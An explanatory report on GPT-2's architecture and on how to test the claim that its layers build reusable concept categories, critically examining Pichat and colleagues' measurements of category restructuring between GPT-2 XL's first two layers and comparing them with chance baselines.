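# Do GPT-2's layers build reusable concept categories? How the claim is tested

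## What GPT-2's layers compute and what a claim about categories asserts

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI published in 2019. Given some text, a GPT-2 model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its layers are stacked, and each one takes lists of numbers from the layer before and adds to them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) argue that they stand for categories, and that each layer extracts parts of the previous layer's categories and combines them into new ones. They look for this process between the first two layers of the largest GPT-2 model.

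Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced four sizes of GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and trained them on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web documents. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and represents each piece of text by 768 numbers, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers. The paper lists 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for GPT-2 small and 1,542 million for GPT-2 XL. OpenAI later said it had miscounted, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) gives 124 million and 1,558 million, but both sets of figures are still used.

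By 2026 these models are far weaker than current ones, but researchers still use them for practical reasons. The weights are public. OpenAI completed their staged release with *GPT-2 1.5B release*, and anyone can download the small model under a permissive licence from Hugging Face's *gpt2* page. The small model also runs on an ordinary laptop. For the larger GPT-2 XL, OpenAI published data on all 307,200 neurons with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces, lists text samples with each neuron's activations, a machine-written explanation, the tokens with the highest average activation and the most strongly connected neurons in other layers. According to the documentation, OpenAI ran the models with a slightly different activation function from GPT-2's, which shifted the values for GPT-2 small by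 a median of 0.0090 and, for one value in a thousand, by more than 0.17.

Work on the small model continues on this basis. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for internal signs that the model is about to fail at a grammatical task, *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines the neurons in its last layer, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) looks for the parts that carry stereotypes.

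### From text to the residual stream

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens comes from a procedure that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges adjacent pairs that occur often. Radford and colleagues found that this procedure wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between letters and punctuation but still allowed merges with spaces. "Dog", "dog" and "dog" with a space in front therefore remain separate tokens. As a result, a list of animal tokens will contain some animals several times, while rarer names are split into pieces that have nothing to do with animals.

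When GPT-2 XL processes the sentence "The farmer fed the horse", it looks up the last token's embedding in a table. This embedding is a list of 1,600 numbers that is the same wherever "horse" occurs. The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a running total for this token to which every block adds its output.

A copy of OpenAI's code on DagsHub shows that each layer then performs two steps:

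x ← x + attention(norm(x))
x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

The "norm" in both lines is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each. This changes only the copy that enters the block, not the running total.

Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads (12 in GPT-2 small) that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It multiplies the query for "horse" with the keys of "horse" and every earlier token, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Another matrix converts this average back to 1,600 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. The list for "horse" may then contain information about "farmer" and "fed".

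The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, which is 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Each neuron multiplies the normalised stream by its input weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It applies a function called GELU to the sum, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a list of output weights, which contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The MLP multiplies each neuron's list by its activation and adds the results to the stream.

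### What a neuron in layer 1 receives

OpenAI's code counts layers from zero, so the first two are layer 0 and layer 1. Write e for the embedding of "horse", p for its position, a₀ and m₀ for what attention and the MLP add in layer 0, and a₁ for what attention adds in layer 1. When the MLP of layer 1 begins its work, the stream for "horse" is

r = e + p + a₀ + m₀ + a₁

and the activation of neuron j in that layer is

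GELU(wⱼ · norm(r) + bⱼ)

where wⱼ holds the neuron's input weights and bⱼ its constant.

Only one of the five terms, m₀, comes directly from the layer-0 neurons at this token. The sum still contains the full embedding and whatever layer-0 attention added from the earlier words. The term a₁ can also include layer-0 neuron outputs, but mostly those computed at other tokens, such as "farmer". The normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole sum, so how much each term is scaled depends on all five.

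This differs from the textbook network, in which each layer's neurons feed directly into the next. Pichat and colleagues use the textbook formula, a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, and take the inputs to be the activations of the preceding layer's neurons. In GPT-2 XL, a layer-1 neuron applies its weights to the 1,600 numbers of the normalised stream, and the outputs of the 6,400 layer-0 neurons reach it only as part of that mixture. OpenAI's connection data do measure how strongly a given layer-0 neuron pushes a given layer-1 neuron along the direct path, but this figure leaves out four of the five terms in the stream.

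*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) draws two more consequences from the additive design. First, information stays in the stream until a later block cancels it, so a fact about "horse" found in layer 20 may have been there since the embedding. Second, the stream's individual numbers have no special significance, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. A category in the stream is therefore more likely to lie along a direction (a particular mixture of all 1,600 numbers) than in any single number. GELU, however, acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives some reason to examine those neurons one at a time.

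### What a category is

A category can be specified by its extension, the list of its members (dog, cat, horse, cow), or by its rule, the condition for membership (being an animal). Pichat and colleagues describe a neuron's category by its extension, as a set of tokens.

Any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. The four words above name animals, but they also name mammals and domestic animals, and they are all short common nouns. Telling these rules apart requires words that fit some of them but not others. A neuron that follows the rule "animal" should respond to "trout" and "wolf", one that follows "domestic animal" should respond to neither, and one that follows "short common noun" should respond to both and to "cart".

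Even a category's extension is less definite than a list of tokens suggests, for two reasons. First, a neuron's activation is a number, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off, and that choice changes the size of the category. Second, the neuron receives each token in its context. "Duck" has the same embedding in "feed the duck" and "duck under the beam", but attention may have separated the two uses by the time the residual stream reaches an MLP. Ranking tokens by average activation merges the two uses again.

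OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token, so the groups its layers form don't have to match human concepts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined neurons that recur in separately trained copies of the model. The most common type fires almost only when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. A subclass responds most strongly to a single letter and next most strongly to tokens that begin with it; the paper found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. A neuron of this kind for the letter "h" would group "horse" with "house" and "hotel", but not with "cow". *Darkness Visible* reports a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small whose activation marks which of two processing paths the MLP is on. The same paper leaves about 3,040 of that layer's 3,072 neurons unexplained. OpenAI says some neurons may represent single concepts that people have no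 word for, in which case a human label would miss the category.

### Four claims of increasing strength

The idea that GPT-2's layers build reusable concept categories combines four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the next. Each is a stronger claim about the model's computation than the one before and takes more work to establish. But the claims do not strictly imply one another, because a model could reuse a category that it never had to build.

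The weakest claim is selectivity, meaning that some unit, such as a neuron, responds to animal words and not to others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a strict version, in which the neuron must activate on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. Failing to activate on "trout" counts against this claim, as does responding strongly to "Tuesday". The second failure is common because many neurons are polysemantic, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines as firing for unrelated inputs. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, even those with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. A milder version claims only that the neuron prefers animal words, so such errors don't refute it. This version fails if new animal words activate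 the neuron no more than other nouns of similar frequency.

A layer can hold a category in a pattern spread over many neurons, even if no single neuron is selective for it. The claim of readability is therefore that an observer can tell from a layer's activations whether the current token is an animal. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels. They train it on "dog", "horse" and a few hundred other words, then test it on animals that were not in the training set. If it does no better on these than a probe trained on shuffled labels, the claim fails for that layer, at least for categories that a linear rule can separate. Even a successful probe on layer 1 may only recover what was already in the embedding table, since the embedding e remains in the sum, so researchers should run the same probe on the embeddings before attributing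 the category to layer 1.

A probe finds only categories that someone chose beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns to represent each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The hope is that each direction will stand for one kind of input, even where each neuron stands for several. The autoencoder that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses for GPT-2 small has 24,576 directions for a stream of 768 numbers. The set is so large because many neurons write to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. A direction that responds to animal words is a candidate category, and it must pass the same selectivity tests as a neuron.

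Pichat's thesis belongs to the next level, composition, where a later category consists of parts of earlier ones. Suppose that layer 0 has one neuron for animals and another for farm vocabulary, and that a layer-1 neuron responds to "horse" and "cow" but not to "wolf" or "tractor". These shared members don't establish that the later neuron took a part from each of the earlier two, because all three neurons receive the embeddings of "horse" and "cow" and might have picked up the resemblance there independently. If pairs of neurons with no strong connection share as many members as connected pairs do, the overlap is not evidence that later categories are built from earlier ones.

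Ablation tests the link more directly. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes the standard method, which sets the activations of the chosen neurons to zero, leaves all others unchanged, and runs the rest of the model. If the layer-1 neuron responds to "horse" and "cow" as before when the animal neuron is set to zero, the layer-1 category was not built from the animal neuron. Other layer-0 neurons may have carried the same information, so a null result for one neuron does not refute composition in general. If the response persists after every layer-0 neuron that distinguishes animals is set to zero, it must come from the embedding or the attention blocks, and the layer-1 category is not composed from layer-0 neuron categories in this case.

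The claim of reuse says that the model uses the same internal representation of "animal" in different contexts, for instance when it continues "A horse is a kind of" and when it continues "The horse hurt its". Patching can test this, whereas a probe or a list of top tokens cannot, because information can be present in the residual stream without any later block using it. A researcher runs the model on "A cart is a kind of", replaces the supposed animal component at "cart" with the one recorded at "horse", and checks whether "animal" becomes a likelier continuation. The researcher then makes the same replacement in "The cart hurt its" and checks whether "leg" becomes likelier. If only the first prediction changes, even though the model handles both horse sentences well, then the second context relies on something else, and the label "animal" covers two representations.

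The early evidence for single neurons is discouraging. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons and found little or no evidence that they carry the effect of the concepts in their explanations. OpenAI had already warned that its explanations cover only what makes a neuron fire. Its example was a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences.

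## The claim that GPT-2 XL rebuilds categories between its first two layers

Michael Pichat's group, Neocognition, developed the restructuring thesis in a series of papers from 2024 and 2025. The group calls its field the neuropsychology of artificial intelligence, meaning that it describes artificial neurons with concepts from human cognitive psychology, such as category, similarity and attention. Its evidence comes from the data OpenAI published on GPT-2 XL, and the group has studied the MLP neurons in that model's first two layers.

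*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) compares the tokens that activate the same neuron. Later papers connect the two layers. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) examines which tokens a layer-1 neuron shares with the layer-0 neurons most strongly connected to it. The restructuring paper compares these shared sets with one another and measures how far the layer-1 neuron's category lies from the categories of those layer-0 neurons. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) uses the shared sets to build a geometric model of the neuron. The definitions hardly change from paper to paper, so one can describe the work as a single procedure.

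### How the group finds a category and its parts

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on text excerpts of 64 tokens and recorded how strongly each token activated each neuron. For each of the 12,800 neurons in layers 0 and 1, Pichat's group ranks the tokens by average activation and keeps the top 100, which it calls core-tokens. It treats this list as the extension of the neuron's category, and a token's average activation as its degree of membership. OpenAI wrote its neuron explanations from the five excerpts with the strongest activations. Pichat and colleagues considered this too narrow because it misses much of the variety of tokens to which a neuron responds. Their cut-off gives every neuron a category of exactly 100 tokens, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, regardless of how many tokens the neuron responds to.

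The group then links the layers. For each layer-1 neuron, called the target neuron, it looks up as many as ten layer-0 neurons with the highest positive connection weights in OpenAI's data. These are the target's precursor neurons. OpenAI computes each connection weight from the earlier neuron's output weights, the later neuron's input weights and the scale of the normalisation between them, so the connection weight doesn't depend on any text. With ten precursors for each of the 6,400 target neurons, there are 64,000 pairs.

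The group calls a precursor's core-tokens taken-tokens if they are also core-tokens of the target, and left-tokens if they are not. This definition requires only that a token be on both lists, not that the target neuron took it from the precursor. The taken-tokens of one pair form a taken-cluster, which the group interprets as a categorical sub-dimension, the part of the precursor's category that passes to the target.

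Most taken-clusters are tiny. Pichat and colleagues found six or more taken-tokens in only 9,007 of the 64,000 pairs (14%). They call this categorical selectivity and regard it as a property of the process, since each target neuron seems to extract only a small part of a precursor's category. Their statistical tests require at least six taken-tokens, so their similarity results cover about one in seven of the strongest connections.

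To measure how alike two tokens are, the group uses cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It can also be negative, although the restructuring paper gives the range as 0 to 1. The group uses GPT-2 XL's input embeddings, which don't change with context as activations do, so the similarity of "charge" and "claim" is always the same. The group decided against using embeddings from the more powerful GPT-4 because a different model may divide up the vocabulary differently. For the clipping paper, the group repeated its measurements with two other sets of embeddings, one from Alibaba and one from BERT, an older language model.

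Finally, the group asks GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to sort each neuron's core-tokens into five clusters and name them. Only one of the restructuring paper's three measurements, distancing, uses these clusters. The other two need only the token lists, activations and embeddings. In the worked examples, however, readers depend heavily on GPT-4o's labels to know what each neuron is supposed to be about.

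### Priming, attention and phasing

The group explains why some tokens pass to the target neuron and others don't with the formula

Σ(wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ) + b

where x is a token's activation on a precursor neuron, w is the weight of the connection to the target, and b is a constant. Each part of the formula gives its name to one of three factors.

Categorical priming, or the x-effect, means that a token that strongly activates a precursor is more likely to strongly activate the target. Categorical attention, or the w-effect, means that a precursor with a larger connection weight has more influence on which tokens become core-tokens of the target. The group took the word "attention" from the psychology of selective attention and applies it to the connection weights between MLP neurons, not to GPT-2's attention heads. Categorical phasing, or the Σ-effect, arises because the formula adds up the contributions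 of all precursors, which favors tokens that activate several of them at once.

An example with invented numbers, which leaves out the constant, shows how the three interact. A target neuron has two precursors, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If "lawsuit" has an activation of 3 on the first precursor and 0 on the second, it contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the target. If "allegedly" has an activation of 2 on both, it contributes 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8. "Allegedly" therefore ranks above "lawsuit" on the target, even though it ranks below it on the first precursor. If the second weight were only 0.1, "allegedly" would contribute 1.2 and rank below "lawsuit" on the target too.

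According to the group, attention and phasing affect the token lists differently. Attention leads to complementation, in which each precursor supplies a different kind of token. The restructuring paper's example is neuron 1 of layer 1, which the group labels "cultural & social contexts". It shares Latin American and Spanish names and places ("Argentine", "Juan", "Nicarag") with one precursor, words about jobs ("transfer", "stint") with another and football vocabulary ("goalkeeper", "relegation", "Southampton") with a third. Phasing leads to intersection, in which several precursors supply the same tokens.

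All three factors follow from the arithmetic of a weighted sum, and a network with random weights would have them too. They describe how a category could form from earlier ones, but they are not evidence that layer 1's categories formed this way. The formula also leaves out the embedding and attention terms in the residual stream.

### Neuron 121 and its precursors

The group's main example of intersection is neuron 121 in layer 1, whose category it interprets as "unverified assertions". One of that neuron's strongest precursors is neuron 3721 in layer 0, labelled "legal concepts". GPT-4o sorted the core-tokens of neuron 3721 into legal terms ("patent", "liability", "arbitration"), accusations ("allegation", "disputed"), claims and charges ("billing", "claim", "charge"), legal actions ("lawsuit", "sue", "litigation") and legal roles ("defendant", "plaintiff", "lawyers"). The two neurons share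 core-tokens including "charges", "claims", "accusations", "allegations" and "alleging". The group calls this shared set "legal allegations".

Pichat and colleagues emphasise that "legal allegations" is not one of the five clusters. Its tokens come from several of them, which the authors take as a sign that the target neuron constructs a new grouping rather than picking up an existing one. This argument depends on how GPT-4o divided the list. If it had put accusations and charges into one cluster, the same tokens would have looked like a selection from an existing group.

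Two other precursors have vaguer labels but share very similar tokens with neuron 121:

| Precursor in layer 0 | Label of its category | Label of the taken-tokens | Some of the taken-tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3721 | legal concepts | legal allegations | claim, claimed, allege, allegedly, accusation, charges |
| 6356 | document elements | speculative claims | claim, claimed, allege, allegedly, infamous, notorious, rumor |
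| 5207 | linguistic elements | speculative claims | claim, allegedly |

"Claim" and "allegedly" are taken-tokens of all three precursors, while "purported", "reportedly", "alleges" and "alleged" are taken-tokens of two. The group explains the overlap by phasing, because tokens that activate several precursors are the most likely to activate the target strongly. Three of these six tokens are forms of "allege", so the overlap involves only four separate words.

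The group has built what it calls a genetic neuron viewer to display such cases for the transition from layer 0 to layer 1 ("genetic" refers to the genesis of a category). In some of the cases it describes, the tokens have spelling or sound in common rather than meaning. For example, neuron 28 in layer 1 shares "be", "beau", "bei" and "beaver" with one precursor and "AE", "EA", "EE" and "IE" with another. In the clipping paper, Pichat and colleagues sort such cases into semantic and graphemic types. One semantic case separates everyday audio words ("listen", "Speakers") from technical ones ("kHz", "Codec"), and one graphemic case separates "ID", "pid" and "IDA" from "mom", "phone" and "Ratio".

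Other examples fit their labels less well. Neuron 49 in layer 1 is supposed to represent "catastrophic phenomena", and one of its clusters, "natural disasters", includes "katrina" and "havoc". The neuron shares "qaida", "nightmare", "malware" and "ransomware" with a precursor labelled "current affairs". But that precursor's left-tokens include "typhoon", "tornado", "wildfire" and "irma", which should be among the first tokens a catastrophe detector takes. A second precursor supplies "spiral", "scourge" and "ginny", a set the authors label "magical & mystical elements". They trace "ginny" to Ginny Weasley in *Harry Potter*. The label "catastrophic phenomena" doesn't capture what distinguishes the taken-tokens from the left-tokens here.

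### What the group measured between the layers

Clipping is the group's term for the separation of taken-tokens from the rest of a precursor's category. It borrows the idea from image editing, where one cuts a figure out of its background. If a target neuron extracts a coherent part of the category, the taken-tokens should be more similar to one another than the precursor's core-tokens are in general. Pichat and colleagues therefore calculated

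d = mean(cos(taken-tokens)) − mean(cos(core-tokens))

for each of the 9,007 taken-clusters with at least six tokens. The mean similarity was .537 for taken-tokens and .399 for core-tokens. The difference was positive in 94.6% of the clusters, and a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by the ranks of their values, found it significant in 81.3%. Left-tokens had a mean similarity of .394, almost the same as that of the full lists. The group calls this result categorical reduction.

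The size of the effect depends on the embeddings. With Alibaba's, the means were .681 and .585, and the difference was positive in 93.1% of cases. With BERT's, they were .907 and .892, and the difference was positive in only 68.1% of cases. In the paper's example, a precursor of neuron 3000, the taken-tokens were clearly more similar than the core-tokens in the GPT-2 XL and Alibaba embeddings but slightly less similar in BERT's. The paper suggests that the other embeddings are less suited to the way GPT-2 divides its vocabulary. BERT's embeddings also give nearly every pair of tokens a similarity close to .9, which leaves little room for a difference.

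Some taken-clusters are easy to recognise. For example, neuron 10 in layer 1 shares "reimburse", "subsidy", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare" with one of its precursors, and these tokens clearly belong to health insurance. The paper also applies two dimension-reduction methods, PCA and t-SNE, and in both, taken-tokens and left-tokens tend to centre on different regions of the embedding space.

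The restructuring paper moves from single taken-clusters to the relation between them. If phasing favors tokens that activate several precursors, the sets that a target neuron shares with its different precursors should resemble one another. Pichat and colleagues call this partial categorical confluence, and measured it as

m = mean(cos(tokens of cluster x, tokens of cluster y))

where x and y are taken-clusters of the same target neuron but of different precursors. They left out duplicate tokens and clusters with fewer than six members. Over 9,463 comparisons the mean was .453, and 72.2% of the values were below .5. The paper refers to the mean as a semantic distance, but it is a similarity, so higher values mean closer clusters.

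The authors interpret these numbers as support for both parts of their hypothesis. They attribute the similarity between the clusters to phasing, and the fact that the clusters are far from identical to attention. The mean of .453 is slightly above the .399 that the clipping paper reports for the core-tokens of a single precursor. But both clusters in each comparison consist entirely of core-tokens of the same target neuron, which alone could make them somewhat alike.

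The next measurement concerns activations. Priming on its own would suggest that the taken-tokens are simply the tokens with the highest activations on the precursor. The group predicted something else. Two tokens with similar activations on one precursor may differ in whether they also activate others, so only one of them may reach the target's list. The taken-tokens should then be scattered over the precursor's range of activations, which the group calls activational dispersion. Its measure is

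d = mean(|aₓ − aᵧ|) − Q₁(|aₙ − aₘ|)

where aₓ and aᵧ are the activations of two taken-tokens and aₙ and aₘ those of two core-tokens. Q₁ is the first quartile, the value below which the closest quarter of all core-token pairs lie. A positive d means that the taken-tokens are on average further apart than this, which would usually be true of core-tokens picked at random as well. Over 9,007 clusters d was positive in 88.4% of cases, with a mean of .331. When the group measured the same taken-tokens by their activations on the target neuron, d was again positive in 88.4% of cases, and the mean was .432.

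The last measurement is supposed to show that layer 1 divides up tokens differently from layer 0. For this categorical distancing, the group compared the GPT-4o clusters of each target neuron with those of its precursors:

d = mean(cos(tokens of x, tokens of y)) − mean(cos(tokens of x))

Here x is a cluster of the precursor and y is a cluster of the target. The value is negative if the tokens of x are less similar to those of y than to one another. The group calculated it for 138,367 pairs of clusters from 4,692 target neurons. The mean was −.142, and 99.8% of the values were negative. However, GPT-4o's task was to put related tokens together, so the tokens within x are likely to be close to one another from the start.

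A count of common tokens points in the same direction. The group calculated

d′ = n − nₓ/10

where n is the number of tokens that the two clusters share and nₓ the number of tokens in the precursor's cluster. The result is negative if they share less than a tenth of the precursor's cluster. This was the case for 97.8% of the pairs, which had .349 tokens in common on average. The figures imply that a precursor's cluster contained about 16 tokens. For the authors, both results mean that the target neuron has created a new category, and they regard such distance from earlier categories as the main function of successive layers, which have to overcome the limits of the original embeddings.

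The restructuring thesis needs both clipping, which concerns what a target neuron shares with its precursors, and distancing, which concerns how much it differs from them. If a layer-1 neuron kept its precursor's whole list, it would only copy the category, and if it shared nothing, there would be no sign that it had built on that category. But nearly any overlap between these extremes fits the thesis, so these measurements couldn't refute it without first specifying how much overlap to expect between connected neurons. The group's chi-square tests compare the percentages of positive or negative values with an even split, so they don't show whether unconnected neurons would give different results.

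### Sub-dimensions inside a single neuron

Before studying the links between layers, Pichat and colleagues examined how similarity relates to activation within one neuron. They first found that core-tokens with nearly the same activation on a neuron are not especially similar in meaning, as measured by their embeddings. They then investigated whether this changes at higher activations by ranking each neuron's 100 core-tokens from weakest to strongest activation, calculating the cosine similarity between each token and the next, and averaging the results over all 6,400 neurons of a layer.

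The similarity rose slowly up to about rank 40, then faster, and steeply from about rank 80. Its mean was .38 in layer 0 and .42 in layer 1, and the averaged curves peaked at .48 and .55. Three other sets of embeddings gave the same pattern, which the group calls categorical convergence. The pattern is weaker in individual neurons than in the averaged curves. The rank correlation between activation and similarity was positive for 74% of neurons in layer 0 and 81% in layer 1, but significant for only 33% and 40%. Its mean was only .10 in layer 0 and .13 in layer 1.

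The proposed explanation is again phasing. The tokens with the highest activations receive contributions from several precursors at once, so they must fit several sub-dimensions, which few kinds of token can do. A token with a lower activation may fit only one. Two neighbouring tokens in the middle of the ranking may therefore be activated through different precursors, like a football term and a Spanish first name on neuron 1. This would explain why many neurons seem to have a single meaning among their top tokens and several unrelated meanings further down the list.

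A subsequent study, which Pichat and colleagues summarise in the polysemy paper, looked at the clusters within a neuron's category. The clusters' activations overlap, and no cluster has a clear band of values. Clusters with low mean activations differ little in their means, and the differences are larger when at least one cluster has a high mean. Tokens with the highest activations are also more homogeneous than those with lower activations. The group calls this effect intra-neuronal attention, which is unrelated to attention heads, and describes it as subtle but systematic. In their account, high activation singles out the most coherent part of a neuron's category for the next layer. This is an interpretation, since the findings concern only how tokens are distributed over activation values.

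The polysemy paper combines these ideas in a new account of why neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons. Pichat and colleagues instead look inside the neuron, describing a layer-1 neuron as a vector space whose axes are the sub-dimensions it has extracted from its precursors. The axes are not at right angles, because the taken-clusters partly resemble one another. They present this as an alternative view compatible with superposition, and compare the two to the wave and particle descriptions in physics.

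To test the model, they gave each core-token j of a neuron i a score for each sub-dimension k:

sᵢⱼₖ = mean cosine similarity between token j and the tokens of taken-cluster k

They interpret these scores as the token's coordinates, and the mean score over all the clusters as the degree to which the token belongs to all the sub-dimensions together. If the model is right, tokens with higher activations should have higher means.

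Only 614 of the 6,400 layer-1 neurons had enough taken-tokens for the main comparison, which required at least three taken-clusters of six or more tokens and at least 40 different tokens in total. For each of these neurons, the group compared the ten core-tokens with the highest activations to the ten with the lowest. The mean score was .4265 for the highest and .3991 for the lowest, a difference of .0274. The difference was positive in 78% of the neurons and significant in 22.8%. The group notes that a neuron's core-tokens are already fairly similar to one another, which limits the difference, and suggests that including weaker tokens could make it much larger.

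A second analysis gave much higher figures. The group averaged 612 neurons with exactly three usable taken-clusters into a single "mean neuron", whose first token averages the weakest core-token of each neuron, and so on up to the hundredth. In this mean neuron, the rank correlation between activation and score (Kendall's tau) lay between .78 and .85 for the three sub-dimensions. Averaging over hundreds of neurons removes most of the differences between them, so these correlations show that the trend is regular across the layer, but not that activation predicts the score well in any particular neuron. The much weaker results for individual neurons suggest that it often doesn't.

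### Piaget's abstraction and the authors' reservations

The group interprets its findings using the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's distinction between two kinds of abstraction. Simple abstraction picks out a perceptible property of an object, such as its color or weight. Reflective abstraction builds a more general structure from one's own mental operations. Piaget's example was the transition from calculating with particular numbers in arithmetic to reasoning about the operations themselves in algebra.

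Piaget divided reflective abstraction into three stages, and Pichat and colleagues find all three in the formula for a neuron. In the first stage, abstraction proper, the model extracts x, the activation on a precursor. They argue that this activation is a product of the network's own activity rather than a property of the token. In the second, reflection, the model projects x onto a higher plane, the next layer. In the third, reasoning, the weights, the sum, the constant and the activation function recombine the projected activations into a new category. Pichat and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Gérard Vergnaud, who held that people act on concepts and rules they may never put into words. In their account, a neuron's category corresponds to such a concept (a "concept-in-act"), and the formula that combines categories corresponds to such a rule (a "theorem-in-act").

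The group uses this framework to make a philosophical point, that the network constructs a neuron's categories because they are useful for its task rather than copying divisions that already exist in the world. In their view, these categories needn't match any human concept. The comparison with Piaget only renames the terms of a weighted sum, so it adds no prediction, and the measurements would be the same without it. The measurements also don't support the claim that each layer's categories are more efficient than those of the layer before. Supporting it would require linking the categories to how well GPT-2 XL predicts text, and the restructuring paper reports only activations, overlaps and similarities.

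The authors call their work exploratory and limit it to layers 0 and 1 and to at most ten precursors per target to keep the analysis simple. They warn that GPT-4o's clusters are not "intrinsic semantic realities" and that another method would produce different ones. They also say that the results on confluence and distancing are relative to GPT-2 XL's own embeddings, the only measure used in the restructuring paper. In the clipping paper, they acknowledge that their data only partly met the usual conditions for PCA, and that with 64,000 cases even small effects can become statistically significant.

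The restructuring paper does not consistently observe these limits. Its results section describes the findings on confluence and distancing as consistent or compatible with the hypotheses, and only dispersion as supported and confirmed. The discussion, however, presents all three effects as demonstrated. The abstract describes a process in which "each successive" layer abstracts and combines the categories of the previous one, but the evidence comes from only the first of GPT-2 XL's 47 transitions between neighbouring layers.

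## Comparing the reported similarities with chance

A chance baseline is the value a statistic takes when the structure it is supposed to detect is absent. To calculate one, a researcher defines what "absent" means, produces token lists or pairs of neurons that fit the definition, and computes the same statistic on them. Pichat's group instead compared most of its percentages with an even split, which assumes that a difference would be positive half the time by chance. That assumption is about right for the similarity of taken-tokens, but badly wrong for dispersion and distancing. The baselines below are this report's own calculations from the group's published figures.

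### Dispersion among random tokens

The dispersion statistic compares an average distance between activations with the first quartile of such distances. An average usually lies well above the first quartile, so d should be positive even if the taken-tokens were chosen arbitrarily.

A simple case shows by how much. Suppose that a precursor's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distance t between two random tokens then has the density 2(1 − t), and its mean is 1/3. The share of distances below t is 1 − (1 − t)². Setting this to one quarter gives the first quartile:

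Q₁ = 1 − √.75 ≈ .134

For tokens chosen at random, d therefore averages .333 − .134 = .199. A selection gives a negative d only if its tokens happen to lie close together. Random selections of six tokens, the smallest cluster size the group accepted, give a negative d about 1% of the time, and larger selections do so less often.

Real activations probably aren't spread evenly, because a list of top tokens tends to have many tokens near the cut-off and few far above it. If the activations follow an exponential distribution, which has this shape, six random tokens still give a positive d about 98% of the time.

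Pichat and colleagues found a positive d in 88.4% of clusters, which shows that taken-tokens seldom form a narrow band of activations. But random tokens don't form one either, so the result isn't evidence that a process disperses the taken-tokens. In both simple cases, random tokens produce a positive d more often than the taken-tokens did, which would mean that the taken-tokens lie closer together than chance predicts. A few extreme activation values could lower the random figure, so a proper test would use each precursor's own values. It would draw a thousand random sets of the same size as the real cluster from the 100 core-tokens and find where the real cluster falls among them.

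### Distancing between any two clusters

Distancing compares the similarity between a precursor's cluster and a target's cluster with the similarity within the precursor's cluster. GPT-4o formed the clusters by grouping related tokens, so comparing a cluster with almost any other set of tokens should give a negative value, even if both sets come from the same neuron. In the group's example, neuron 3721, "defendant" and "plaintiff" should be closer to each other than to "patent" and "arbitration", although all four tokens are on the same list and no layer has transformed anything.

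If a target neuron copied its precursor's list exactly and GPT-4o divided both lists into the same five clusters, there would be 25 ways to pair a cluster from one list with a cluster from the other. Five of these would pair a cluster with its own copy. The other 20 would pair different clusters and should all give negative values, so a layer that changed nothing would still show "distancing" in 80% of comparisons. The group's figure of 99.8% is higher, which is evidence against exact copying, but hardly anyone would have expected a layer to copy exactly.

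Without a control set of unconnected neurons, the published average of −.142 for connected pairs can't show whether a target's categories are unusually far from those of its precursors. A researcher could build this control by comparing the same target clusters with clusters from layer-0 neurons whose connection weight to the target is close to zero. If these pairs averaged −.20, the categories of connected neurons would be closer than usual, which is the opposite of distancing. If they averaged −.10, the categories of connected neurons would indeed be further apart than those of unconnected ones.

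The group's count of common tokens has a similar weakness. Two clusters count as distant if they share less than a tenth of the tokens in the precursor's cluster. That cluster averages about 16 tokens, so a pair normally counts as distant if it shares one token or none. But two random sets of 16 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share only about .005 on average. If the target's clusters are about as large as the precursor's, the reported .349 is about 65 times that number, so the overlap is much larger than between random sets, though small in absolute terms.

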